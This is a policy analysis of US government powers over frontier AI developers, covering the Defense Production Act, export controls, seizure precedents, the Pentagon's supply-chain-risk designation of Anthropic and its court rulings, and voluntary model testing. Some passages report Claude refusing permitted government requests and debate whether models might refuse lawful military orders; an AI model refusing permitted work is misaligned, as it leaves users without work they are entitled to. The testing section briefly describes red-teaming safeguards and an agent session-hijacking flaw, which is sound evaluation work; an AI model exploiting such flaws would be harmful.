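The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is the broadest of these laws. Congress has to renew it periodically, and most of it is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The latest extension came in a stopgap spending law that the president signed on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. That law's only change to the DPA was to replace the previous expiry date, 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). The White House budget office has since asked for another stopgap until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), and Congress could extend the DPA in the same bill.

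Short lapses have happened before. Taxpayers for Common Sense lists one from October 1990 to August 1991 and another in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably keep placing orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Four provisions never expire, including one that protects firms from liability when they obey a DPA order and one that covers the review of foreign investment.

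A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and rewrite much of it. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Priority orders

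Title I of the DPA lets the president require a firm to accept a contract and perform it before other work. The president must consider the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and find that the firm is capable of performing it. National defence here includes energy, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities directly.

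The president must find that a material is scarce and essential before using Title I to control its general distribution in the marketplace. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a further condition, but the statute requires it only for that kind of control, not for an order to one supplier.

Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a government order carries one of two ratings, DX or DO. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated work. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for a server also covers the chips inside it. The supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for an unrated one. A person who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

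A supplier must reject a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, it may also refuse an order on several other grounds, three of which matter for AI.

| Ground for refusal | How a developer might use it |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | The government rejects the usage policy that other customers accept |
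| The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service | The developer sells access to its model but has never sold the weights |
| The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | The developer uses an unreleased model only for its own research |

The House bill would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would probably restrain presidents less than it appears to, because dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time and a president can declare another.

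### Could a priority order make a developer hand over a model?

Suppose the Department of War places three rated orders under the DPA: one for computing time, one for an existing model, and one for a version of that model retrained without its restrictions. The department reportedly threatened to use the DPA during its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, but no such order is publicly known and no court has ruled on one.

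Computing time is the easiest case. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips, commercial customers have booked 95,000 of them, and the government orders 20,000 for 90 days. The company must supply the 5,000 idle chips and take another 15,000 from its customers, who can't claim damages for the delay. If earlier rated orders had already taken 90,000 chips, the company would have to reject the start date and offer a later one. A developer that rents chips for its own work could refuse the order because it doesn't sell computing time.

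The government also has a good case for access to an existing model. A developer that sells access to businesses already performs the service, and the order would only give the government priority over other customers. But the developer could argue that its usage policy is a regular term of sale, and that a buyer who will not accept it has no right to the service. The government could reply that "terms of sale or payment" means matters such as price, credit and delivery. It could also check whether the developer has relaxed the policy for other customers, since many exceptions would weaken the claim that the policy is a regular term.

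The government would find it harder to demand a copy of the model weights if the developer has never supplied one. It could then invoke the allocation power, which covers materials, services and facilities and does not depend on what a firm usually sells. It could also have Commerce direct the developer to accept the order, because Commerce's regulations, not the statute, set the grounds for refusal. The developer would argue that Congress wrote the allocation power for distributing scarce goods, and that a file anyone can copy is not scarce in that sense.

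The government has its weakest case with the retrained model, but it does have some arguments. The statute requires only that a firm be capable of the work, and its definition of services includes effort needed to develop a critical technology. Developers already adapt models for particular customers. There is also a partial precedent from March 2020, when President Trump told health officials to use the DPA to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it had not made before. But General Motors had already started working on them with a ventilator company and did not fight the order, so no judge decided whether it was lawful.

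The developer could argue that the power to prioritize one contract over another does not include the power to order the design of a new product. It could add that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It could also argue under the First Amendment that its choices about what its model will and won't write are a form of expression, so an order to change them would compel speech. The government would reply that it is buying a tool for its own use and that nobody would mistake the output for the company's opinion. That reply seems strong for software that searches for flaws in computer networks, but weaker for a model that writes political text.

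A court would therefore probably uphold an order for computing time from a firm that sells it, or for access to a commercial model. It is much more doubtful that a court would uphold an order to hand over a model's weights or to retrain it. Officials also might not be able to tell whether the developer's engineers had made a real effort at retraining.

### Funding powers

Title III of the DPA lets the government expand supply with loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. For purchases and subsidies, the president must personally determine that the item is essential to national defence and that industry would not otherwise provide enough of it in time. Such support needs an act of Congress if it totals more than $50 million for one shortfall. The president can waive some of these requirements in an emergency.

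Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

The whole request equals only about 4% of the four big technology firms' capital spending for 2026. A subsidy for AI models would also be hard to justify on the ground that private industry isn't building them. Title III could do more for supplies that developers are short of, such as electricity. In April 2026 Trump determined that natural gas transmission, processing and storage were essential to national defence and used Title III to increase supply.

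That example also shows how broadly defence can be defined. By October the latest funds were going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The Biden administration's earlier use of the same title of the act for clean energy supports this. The House bill would loosen the limits further by raising the $50 million threshold to $100 million and removing the need for an act of Congress above it.

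### Information powers and the 2023 reporting order

The DPA also lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, a purpose that expressly includes studying whether American industry can support national defence.

President Biden used this power on AI in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order told Commerce to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report:

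- their training plans and how they protected the training process;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of safety tests in which staff tried to make the model do harm.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips at roughly 10^15 operations per second each. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26-operation threshold for models in about 29 days.

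The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had begun requiring these reports. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting, but it had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

Critics argued that Biden had turned a power to study industry into a way of regulating AI safety. They had a point about the safety tests, which have little to do with how much industry can produce. The administration's defenders could answer that officials can't judge whether a model is fit for defence without knowing how it behaves and whether someone could steal it. The revocation ended the dispute before a court could settle it. A future president could issue a similar order while the DPA is in force, but it would only give officials information about a model, not the power to stop its release.

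### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The Act does not expire, and officials can use it without declaring an emergency. Commerce can also regulate many products made abroad with American technology or equipment. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Companies have few ways to challenge a decision in court, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the law that usually lets courts review agency decisions.

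The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The main test since then has been total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, above the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which performs about 148 trillion and scores about 2,370.

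Commerce can also act without writing a new rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, although the chip was below the threshold. The government can loosen controls just as quickly. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

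In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the first control on model weights. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Trump administration did later restrict a finished model, when it temporarily limited access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

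Export law would be a poor way to control openly published weights, because the regulations generally exempt published information. Developers could also raise a First Amendment defence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code as expression. Weights are a less obvious case, because people write source code partly to communicate with each other but don't read weights for their meaning.

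Export controls can stop a model or chip from crossing a border, but they cannot make a developer supply either to the US government. They can also apply within the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as exporting it to that person's country. A strict rule on model weights or training methods could therefore require licences for many researchers.

### Emergency economic powers

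The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions and freeze property. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The property or transaction must also involve a foreign country or national. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it earlier, but normally needs enough votes to override a veto.

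Two measures have applied this law to AI. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bans certain American investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train certain large models, but had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

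The Act exempts information and informational materials. In 2020 two federal courts relied on this exemption to block Trump's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and Congress later had to pass a separate law to force a sale. A developer could claim that its model's answers, or even its weights, are also informational materials. The Supreme Court has also read the Act narrowly, ruling in February 2026 that it did not authorise Trump's tariffs.

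Using the Act against an American developer would be difficult because an American company's own conduct is not a foreign threat. Government lawyers could point to foreign shareholders, such as the Gulf state funds that have invested in several AI companies, but owning shares in a company does not normally mean owning part of each of its assets. The Act does not authorise the president to seize a domestic firm or make it produce anything. It permits outright confiscation only of certain foreign property during armed hostilities or after an attack.

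### Using patents without permission

Since 1910 patent owners have been able to claim compensation when the federal government uses their inventions without a licence. Under the current law, section 1498 of title 28, a patent owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an order to stop the use. The same rule applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with the government's consent, and neither use requires an emergency.

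Compensation is often a reasonable royalty. If an agency bought $200 million of equipment and the court set a 5% royalty, the patent owner would receive $10 million. The threat alone can help the government negotiate a lower price. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, the health secretary considered buying generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer then agreed to charge much less.

The law would give the government little help with frontier AI. It could let a contractor use a patented chip design or training method, but it would not require the developer to reveal anything it had kept secret.

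### Past seizures

Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, when congestion was delaying war supplies. He relied on a 1916 law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. The Federal Control Act of 1918 then set each railway's annual compensation at its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. A railway that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years would receive $10 million a year, whatever it earned under government control. The government returned the railways to their owners in March 1920, and federal control cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

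Congress authorised the government to take control of the telephones and telegraphs in July 1918. The Postmaster General took charge of them on 1 August and returned them to the companies a year later. Most of the managers stayed in place, and customers paid higher rates.

President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 without a law authorizing him to do so. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers were about to strike. Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take the mills, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. The companies sued.

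In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Two statutes allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

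Courts now usually apply the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A rated order for cloud computing would fall in the first group. Seizing a developer would probably fall in the second or third. The original DPA contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Judges would probably see the decision to let it expire as evidence that Congress did not want presidents to have the power, though a president's lawyers could argue that an expired law isn't a prohibition.

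A few narrow powers remain, but they fit AI developers poorly. The Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. It concerns "articles or materials", which may not include a file or an online service. The Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. This might cover a data centre's network connections but is unlikely to cover the developer's research. Congress could pass a new law for AI. In 1918 it passed one for telephones within weeks.

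### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, even if the taking is lawful and urgent. Compensation is normally the property's market value when it is taken. Taking an AI developer worth $1 trillion would therefore cost about 3% of annual US GDP, or more than thirty times the Pentagon's request for the Defense Production Act.

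A temporary seizure can also be expensive for the government. The Army took over a laundry during the Second World War, and the laundry's civilian customers went elsewhere. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the lost value of its delivery routes as well as rent for the building. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had to cover losses from a wage increase it had imposed on a mine under its control. An AI developer could make similar claims if its customers moved to a rival or the government ran its clusters at a loss.

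Copying the weights would leave the developer with its model, so the government might argue that it had taken very little. The developer could cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that disclosing them can be a taking. The developer might lose only the price of a government licence if the copy stayed on one secure network, but it could lose most of the model's value if the government gave the copy to competitors.

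### Why taking a firm does not secure its staff

A government that seizes an AI developer gets the company's buildings, chips and files, but the researchers can leave. The Defense Production Act's power to prioritize contracts expressly excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. Courts can sometimes stop a strike, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 1947 case about government-controlled coal mines, but they do not order individuals to stay in a job. Congress could in theory draft researchers into the armed forces, but resentful conscripts are unlikely to do good research.

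Government control did not prevent a strike in 1919, when the Postmaster General was running the telephone system. About 8,000 operators in New England stopped work and won higher pay within a week. AI researchers are fewer and much harder to replace than the operators were. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. California, where many developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

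The government would also have paid for a company whose value depended partly on those people. If a developer worth $1 trillion lost its best researchers after a seizure and its value fell to $600 billion, taxpayers would bear the $400 billion loss. Pay would be another obstacle, because many researchers earn far more than the maximum on the federal government's general pay scale, just under $200,000 a year. The government could hire a contractor that paid market salaries, as it did at the national laboratories, but it would be depending on a private operator again.

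## Can the government set the terms as a customer?

The US government can set terms for the AI it buys, and several frontier developers have accepted them. It has much less power over a developer that refuses. When Anthropic refused in early 2026, the Department of War went further than ending its contract and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that keeps a supplier's products out of certain government systems and out of other contractors' work on those systems. A judge in California struck down one version of that finding in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September.

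### How buying directs a developer

The value of a contract gives the buyer some influence, but the Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies were small. In June and July 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Their combined maximum of $800 million is roughly a thousandth of the four big technology firms' planned capital spending for 2026.

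Access to classified networks matters more to a firm that wants defence work. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it received a top-secret facility clearance, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the company's lawsuit. A rival without a clearance could not quickly catch up. But the department had also come to depend on Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and when officials decided to remove it, they gave their own units 180 days to do so.

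The government can also keep other firms from using a supplier's products in their work. Many contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government, and Anthropic would lose those customers under a ban. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. Its own Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would be about twenty times that maximum.

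### Anthropic's two limits

From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security customers. Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training it to behave in certain ways, running monitoring software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and making customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov the monitoring software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see.

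The usage policy for military customers was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it had to trust the department to follow the policy.

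In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Under such a clause, only the law limits what the government may do with a model, and the law leaves gaps. Agencies can often buy commercial data about Americans without a warrant. No team of analysts could read all of it, but an AI model could combine millions of records into profiles of individuals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that existing law was not written for this kind of surveillance. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't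 ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. Anthropic objected to Claude's use in such weapons mainly because it thought the model would make mistakes that could kill people.

The department replied that officials who answer to an elected president should choose among lawful operations, and that a supplier should have no veto. It also worried that a commander facing incoming missiles could not wait for Anthropic to approve an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that at a December 2025 meeting the company's leaders expected the department to call in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits.

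### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

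Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media, and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cancelling or blocking Claude.

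Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Talks were still going on, and on the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. The company said it had accepted use for all lawful purposes, in a contract that also cited existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. After public criticism, it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had reportedly accepted the "any lawful use" clause for classified systems a few days earlier.

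In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since his company had just lost the business, and OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract. Still, the two companies' positions do seem to differ on paper. OpenAI's limits mostly followed existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses.

A national security directive on AI for the military and intelligence services followed in June 2026. Such a directive binds government agencies, so it affects developers mainly through the contracts those agencies offer.

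### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes that use similar names for the danger but define it differently. Congress wrote both mainly to prevent sabotage and spying, such as a foreign intelligence service hiding malicious code in a computer part.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
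| Who may cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Hostile intent required | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
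| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | Government won on 25 September |

Hegseth's announcement was broader than either statute. Suppose an engineering company uses Claude to write software for a Pentagon radar, design a commercial water pump and run its payroll. The announcement would have barred all three uses. Section 3252 covers only national security systems and certain technology that goes into them, so it could apply to the radar. Under section 4713, the usual contract clause bans an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". That covers the radar but not the pump, and the National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether a payroll or accounting system is covered. Some contractors may remove Claude entirely to be safe.

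### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had argued openly for contract terms, and she saw no reason to think it would secretly sabotage its own model. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

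The government's technical case had also narrowed by then. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has it. A model in use does not change, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone relies on it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

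Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures would not work and to explain this to Congress. His six identical letters to congressional committees contained no such explanation. The government admitted that the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no basis in statute.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no notice or chance to respond beforehand. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. Her order permanently blocks the designation under section 3252 but leaves the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

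### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The appeals court had already refused, on 8 April, to suspend the designation under section 4713 while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI while the United States was at war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

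Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the final opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reasoning turned on the word "manipulate", which they took to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no suggestion of bad motive. The argument has three steps:

1. Anthropic trains Claude, and through training it can build in refusals to do certain tasks.
2. Building in a refusal arranges or controls how the product works, so it counts as manipulating the product.
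3. A refusal can deny the government the use of the product, which is one of the harms the statute lists.

On this reading, the company's reasons are irrelevant. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as asking "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

Katsas also thought the department had good reason to worry. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed its use in an overseas military operation. According to MeriTalk, he concluded that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

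This evidence was fairly thin. The refusals Lin examined happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation was apparently the one in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The court relied on the original training and on the possibility of future updates.

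But the judges asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, a much lower bar than whether it was correct. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court accepted that Hegseth could stop using Claude entirely, without a slow review of each system that used it. It also held that Anthropic's chance to contest the decision afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly.

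The two rulings' readings of the statutes are easier to reconcile than they first appear. The D.C. Circuit accepted that section 3252 probably requires hostile intent and that Anthropic had none. It upheld the ban under the other law because Congress had used a broader word in that law.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken the word "manipulate" out of context. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious additions. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it. Read that way, the phrase means tampering by deception and would not cover Anthropic's restrictions, which the company had announced openly.

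She also worried about other companies. A contractor that can enforce a restriction the secretary dislikes, she wrote, must now agree to his demands or risk being named a national security threat.

The National Law Review gives examples of how far the majority's reading could reach. An online software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill could "deny" the government access, and any developer that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. The majority could answer that, beyond meeting the definition, the secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But the court did not examine those findings closely, which makes that answer less reassuring.

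Henderson's reading also has a difficulty, because Congress wrote "any person" instead of "adversary" in the later statute, which suggests that it wanted a wider law. It is hard to tell from one verb how much wider. Her reading fits the purpose of the Act better than the majority's does, although the majority's fits a dictionary definition.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, with all its judges if necessary. It argues that the panel turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also says that Hegseth bypassed the statute's rules on notice and response, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation. On 18 November the government urged the court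 to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### Was it retaliation?

The courts disagreed more sharply about free speech. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The test is whether the department would have done the same thing if Anthropic had refused the term without any public criticism.

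Lin had direct evidence of motive. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, a day after Amodei's statement. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the department had kept buying from Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. The department had still sought a deal after the company published articles calling for limits.

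The ultimatum of 24 February supports the appeals court's account of why the relationship ended. Hegseth set out the penalty two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the clause, although the press had been covering the dispute for weeks. The ban on all commercial activity is much harder to explain this way, because the military did not need a parts supplier to stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work. A wish to make an example of Anthropic, or to frighten it into signing, explains the ban better. Lin may have seen more punishment in the case partly because she was reviewing the social media announcements as well as the formal designation.

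### Reliable tools and the right to refuse

The military has a serious argument that does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. The America First Policy Institute, the think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates an operational risk if it can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology. An officer who plans a defence around a tool has to know that it will work, because if it fails, the harm falls mostly on the officer and the people nearby rather than on the supplier.

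An "any lawful use" clause gives only part of that assurance. It settles what the contract allows, but refusals come from how the developer trained the model. A model from a company that signed the clause could still refuse or misunderstand a lawful order. The department can test for such failures, as it already did with Claude. No set of tests will cover everything that happens in a war, but that is true of every developer's model.

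Nobody in the case disputed that the department could stop buying Claude. The harder question is how much further it may go. It has a sensible reason to keep Claude out of contractors' military work: a contractor could build the model into a weapon's software, and the department would then depend on Anthropic's terms without having agreed to them. The department could address that problem with a narrow exclusion, after giving the supplier notice and a chance to reply, without calling it a threat to national security or interfering with its other business.

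Officials have wide freedom to choose contractors, even without a formal ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the department could enforce Hegseth's wider order by quietly declining to hire companies that work with Anthropic. A contractor that lost work this way would struggle to prove why.

The military has also lost some use of Claude. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the court record. The article also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos,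 the company's model for finding software flaws.

Lin thought this cooperation was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Michael has described Mythos as a separate matter, and he has a point, because a model that refuses to look for a software flaw causes much less trouble than one that refuses to help intercept a missile. But that difference is a reason to review each system separately, and Hegseth chose to skip that review.

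Anthropic has so far survived the exclusion comfortably. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban, and Anthropic went public on 19 November at almost $2 trillion. It could afford to turn down the Pentagon because most of its customers were elsewhere. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors would probably have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

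## Who decides when a frontier model is released?

In the United States, a frontier developer normally decides when to release a model. No federal statute requires approval first, and government testing before release is voluntary. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

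### How the government tests models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. These agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in return.

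Testers measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Early tests, run jointly with the UK's testing institute, covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. To measure an ability such as finding software flaws, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because a refusal can hide the ability. They then attack the protected version to see whether they can get past its safeguards. Anthropic has supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected.

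When CAISI's testing finds a problem, the agency reports it to the developer. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI could not have ordered the fix, and it has no power to block a release, though it can warn officials who have other powers.

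### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic itself decided not to publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws, because the model could also combine those flaws into attacks. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on the Washington Post, describes how this group grew.

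| Organisations | Who chose them |
|---|---|
| 12 launch partners, all US technology or financial firms | Anthropic, in coordination with security agencies |
| About 40 more US software companies | Anthropic, in consultation with security agencies |
| 111 others, many of them overseas | Anthropic proposed the list and the administration approved it |
| About 50 more | Anthropic, which told officials afterwards |

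According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, about 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. No law required Anthropic to show anyone its list, but once it had, officials expected to see the additions too. One later addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The damage to trust remained, and the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

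### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". Coverage depends only on hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The order left agencies to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

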